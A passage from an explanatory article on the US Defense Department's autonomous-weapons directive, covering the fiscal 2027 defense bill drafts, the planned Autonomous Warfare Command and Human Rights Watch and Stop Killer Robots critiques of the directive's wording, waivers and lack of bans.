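The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea on June 10, in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The draft would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons, that the weapons record how they select targets, and that the department track failures and near misses. Yet the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently didn't think that keeping the review would prevent their use.

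The draft could still make the review harder to get through. It gives a central role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department had cut by two-thirds. A short-staffed office could delay weapons even if the requirements stayed the same. The draft also doesn't directly address the waiver for urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether it would survive.

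The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. Both versions were still drafts in July 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues cautioned that the final text could differ substantially from either.

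Hegseth, meanwhile, announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly operating by October 1. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

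These plans have a lot of money behind them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office that buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. The senior review has clearly not kept the Pentagon out of the field. But the spending doesn't show that any weapon has passed the review, because a drone can be uncrewed without being autonomous in the directive's sense. The new command's mission statement refers to "unmanned capabilities", which could include drones that a pilot flies remotely. Drones that hunt for their own targets would still need two rounds of senior approval, or a waiver, under the 2023 text.

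## How Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and other critics responded

By 2023, the directive's main critics were complaining that it did not ban any autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had once called the 2012 version a moratorium, but in February 2023 it objected, in a joint critique with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the new text "does not absolutely prohibit" the development, production or use of any autonomous weapon.

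A department spokesperson described the policy in similar terms, telling DefenseScoop in September 2023 that the directive was meant to let the department develop and field autonomous weapons, if it needed them, "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law".

### The briefing of January 30, 2023

The critique includes replies to some of its complaints, because campaigners were able to question a Pentagon official who briefed civil society groups on a conference call. Human Rights Watch took notes. The call took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The critique therefore describes the speaker only as an unnamed civilian official. Nothing in it identifies him as Steene or Horowitz, so his answers can't be attributed to either man.

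### Changes in the wording

The 2023 text uses "will" where the 2012 version used "shall". Human Rights Watch and the clinic read "shall" as a legal obligation and "will" as closer to a prediction. The official told them that this was not "an intentional change" and that the department was following its style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", so his explanation is convincing. The 2023 text also uses a stronger word, "must", for the two rounds of senior approval.

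The critics had more to say about the word "control". The 2012 version required weapons to be robust enough that a failure was unlikely to cause an attack on the wrong target or a "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text omits the phrase about loss of control. The official said that the department removed the word for technical accuracy and because people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". His second reason doesn't fit this passage well, because "control" here referred to an enemy hijacking the weapon, which is hard to confuse with a commander's judgment. However, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) still requires designers to allow for "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". It also keeps the phrase "operator control" in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

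Human Rights Watch and the clinic also criticized the new definition of "unintended engagement", the directive's term for the accidents that developers must make less likely. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The critics feared that this change left out indirect harm. For instance, a weapon might hurt civilians by damaging infrastructure they depend on, without targeting them.

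The official replied that the department had wanted to broaden the definition to include anything a weapon targets that it wasn't designed to target. That doesn't cover indirect harm, but the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The quotation in the critique ends just before those words. "Unacceptable" is open to argument, since it means damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, but the definition is still broader than the critics suggested.

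They also noticed that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust but now had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they were. Klare, of the Arms Control Association, found the new phrase six times in the 2023 text and nowhere in the original. The critics were right that it is weaker, though no amount of testing could guarantee that a weapon won't fail. The directive's section on testing still uses "ensure" at the start, with nearly the same list of aims.

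*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, highlights in its abstract that "human operator" was replaced with "operator". Human Rights Watch and the clinic also noticed the change, but they checked the glossary and found that it defines an operator as a person, which makes the change less alarming than it looks.

### Waivers, secrecy and reach

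Many of the critics' larger objections were to things the department had not changed. The deputy secretary could still waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The critique attributes this power to several high-level officials, but only the deputy secretary has it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted the department to limit waivers and be open about its reviews. Congress has since required a little more openness. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. It also amends the previous year's act to cover legal reviews of the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

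The official said little about the record of senior reviews beyond "we are constantly having conversations about weapon systems". The critics also wanted to know who decides that a weapon needs the review. The 2023 text gives only part of the answer. Each military service submits its own weapons, and if a service asks, the department's working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval. The service that wants the weapon therefore seems to make the first decision about whether senior officials must review it. This is a weakness that the critique barely mentions.

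The critics also objected, correctly, that the directive applies only to the Defense Department. In 2023 the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, so police forces, border agencies and the CIA, which had played an active part in drone strikes, had no equivalent rules. But a Pentagon directive couldn't have bound the CIA, so the objection is an argument for the national law or policy that the critics recommended.

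The directive refers officials to existing procedures for foreign sales and adds no export limits of its own. Human Rights Watch and the clinic pointed out that the United States would lose exclusive control of any weapon it sold. Wareham, of Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does nothing to curb proliferation".

### What the critics welcomed, and one mistake

Human Rights Watch and the clinic called the new limit on the area of an attack a positive development. They noted without complaint that the department had added its AI ethics principles and dropped words like "unmanned", a change the official called "purposeful and deliberate". They also thought several of the requirements could help keep people involved in the use of force if officials applied them properly.

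The critics were less sure about the new rules for modified weapons. The rules could address an old criticism that the first armed drones escaped proper scrutiny because the military had originally deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. (The rules address it only partly, because a drone whose remote pilot picks every target is semi-autonomous and still exempt from the senior review.) But the critics suspected, as Klare did, that more detailed procedures would also speed up development.

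In their critique, Human Rights Watch and the clinic mistakenly say that the exemption for local defense, which covers weapons like the Phalanx gun, is for semi-autonomous systems. In the directive it is for "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", and semi-autonomous weapons have a separate exemption. The mistake makes the policy look stricter than it is, because it hides the fact that some weapons that can choose targets and fire at them don't need senior approval. The critics accepted that an exemption for local defense "may be legitimate".

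### The case for prohibition

Human Rights Watch and the clinic want states to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, but only under rules that kept them under meaningful human control. They designed these proposals for a treaty but argue that national policies could contain the same bans.

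The directive contains neither ban. It distinguishes between people and equipment as targets, but mainly to relax the rules for weapons that attack equipment. The critics also object to a new sentence in the definition of failure stating that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". They think never engaging targets might be the right policy for a weapon that people can't meaningfully control.

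Some of their reasons are practical. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle signs of a person's intentions. It would be hard to hold an operator or developer accountable because the weapons are opaque, and biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities.

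The directive addresses part of this, since a weapon that couldn't tell civilians from soldiers should fail its tests and legal review. But outsiders can't see whether officials apply those standards strictly, which critics consider a large part of the problem. Other objections don't depend on how well the weapon works. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable".

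Many governments sided with the critics. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, more than 70 countries regarded a treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable in early 2023. But the clinic also wrote that ten countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, had consistently resisted negotiations. A treaty without them would mostly bind states that weren't building the weapons.

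The United States wanted voluntary rules instead, because it feared a ban would hold back useful technology. Human Rights Watch and the clinic pointed out that a code of conduct the United States proposed in 2021 had won little support. The Political Declaration won more, but US rivals Russia and China did not join.

### Control or judgment

The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in the CCW talks, so the critics paid close attention when the word disappeared from parts of the directive. They prefer "control" because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing harm.

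A person can use judgment before acting and have no control afterward. Someone who mails a letter, for example, uses judgment about what to write and where to send it, but can't control it once it is in the mailbox. Under the directive, some weapons can work the same way, including the missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can call back.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the American standard as flexible, but adds that commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. This goes further than the directive, which requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but does not require that an operator be able to stop every attack. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override, but explicitly isn't limited to them.

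There is a good argument for flexibility. A rule strict enough for an autonomous tank in a town could make a ship's missile defenses useless, because sailors don't have time to consider every shot. The critics reply that nobody knows what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. They are right, but "meaningful" is vague too, and they don't define it in their critique. Their proposed ban on weapons that target people doesn't depend on either word, so it is probably the clearest difference between their position and the department's.

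### What Stop Killer Robots said

Stop Killer Robots has no known statement of its own on the directive. The nearest thing is Wareham's interview with Breaking Defense, in which she called the revised policy "not an adequate response". The critique is also a fair guide to the campaign's views, since Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and the two agree on the basic elements of a treaty.

A Gizmodo headline said the campaign had called "the Pentagon's directive" the most backwards position seen from any state in years, but Ousman Noor, the campaign's government relations manager, was talking about the Political Declaration. In a post on February 16, 2023, Noor named the Declaration and called it worse than the policy the United States had stated at the UN. In a longer statement, Noor called the Declaration "toxic" and urged states to "avoid it entirely".

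Part of this criticism would apply to the directive too. The campaign complained that the Declaration did not prohibit weapons that people couldn't meaningfully control, or recognize the need to ban those that target humans. But it also said the Declaration didn't identify the kinds of limits needed, such as those on time, area and scale of force. The directive at least requires attacks to stay within the time and area that the commander intended.

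### What the two groups have said since

In March 2026, after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on the military use of its AI, Human Rights Watch wrote that the department's January 2026 AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. This is probably wrong, because the requirement is in the directive's 2023 text, which no published version has replaced, and the Arms Control Association still described it as established policy that summer. The memo may have put speed first without repealing anything. Human Rights Watch had criticized the requirement as unclear in 2023, though it evidently still preferred it to having no requirement.

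Since then, Human Rights Watch has written mostly about protecting civilians and getting a treaty. In April, one expert warned that a "sole focus on achieving maximum lethality" was incompatible with protecting civilians, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) contains the group's recommendations to a UN meeting in Geneva in June.

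The experts in the CCW talks then held their final session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the experts' report understated their progress, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The group wanted states to agree at a review conference in November to start negotiations. A few days before the conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 270 groups, also wants new international law to ensure "human control over force".

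Neither group is known to have commented on the revision of the directive that Trump ordered in June 2026. They would probably welcome parts of the Senate committee's draft defense bill, which would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is the kind of outright prohibition the critics found missing from the directive, but the association reports no similar ban for conventional weapons.
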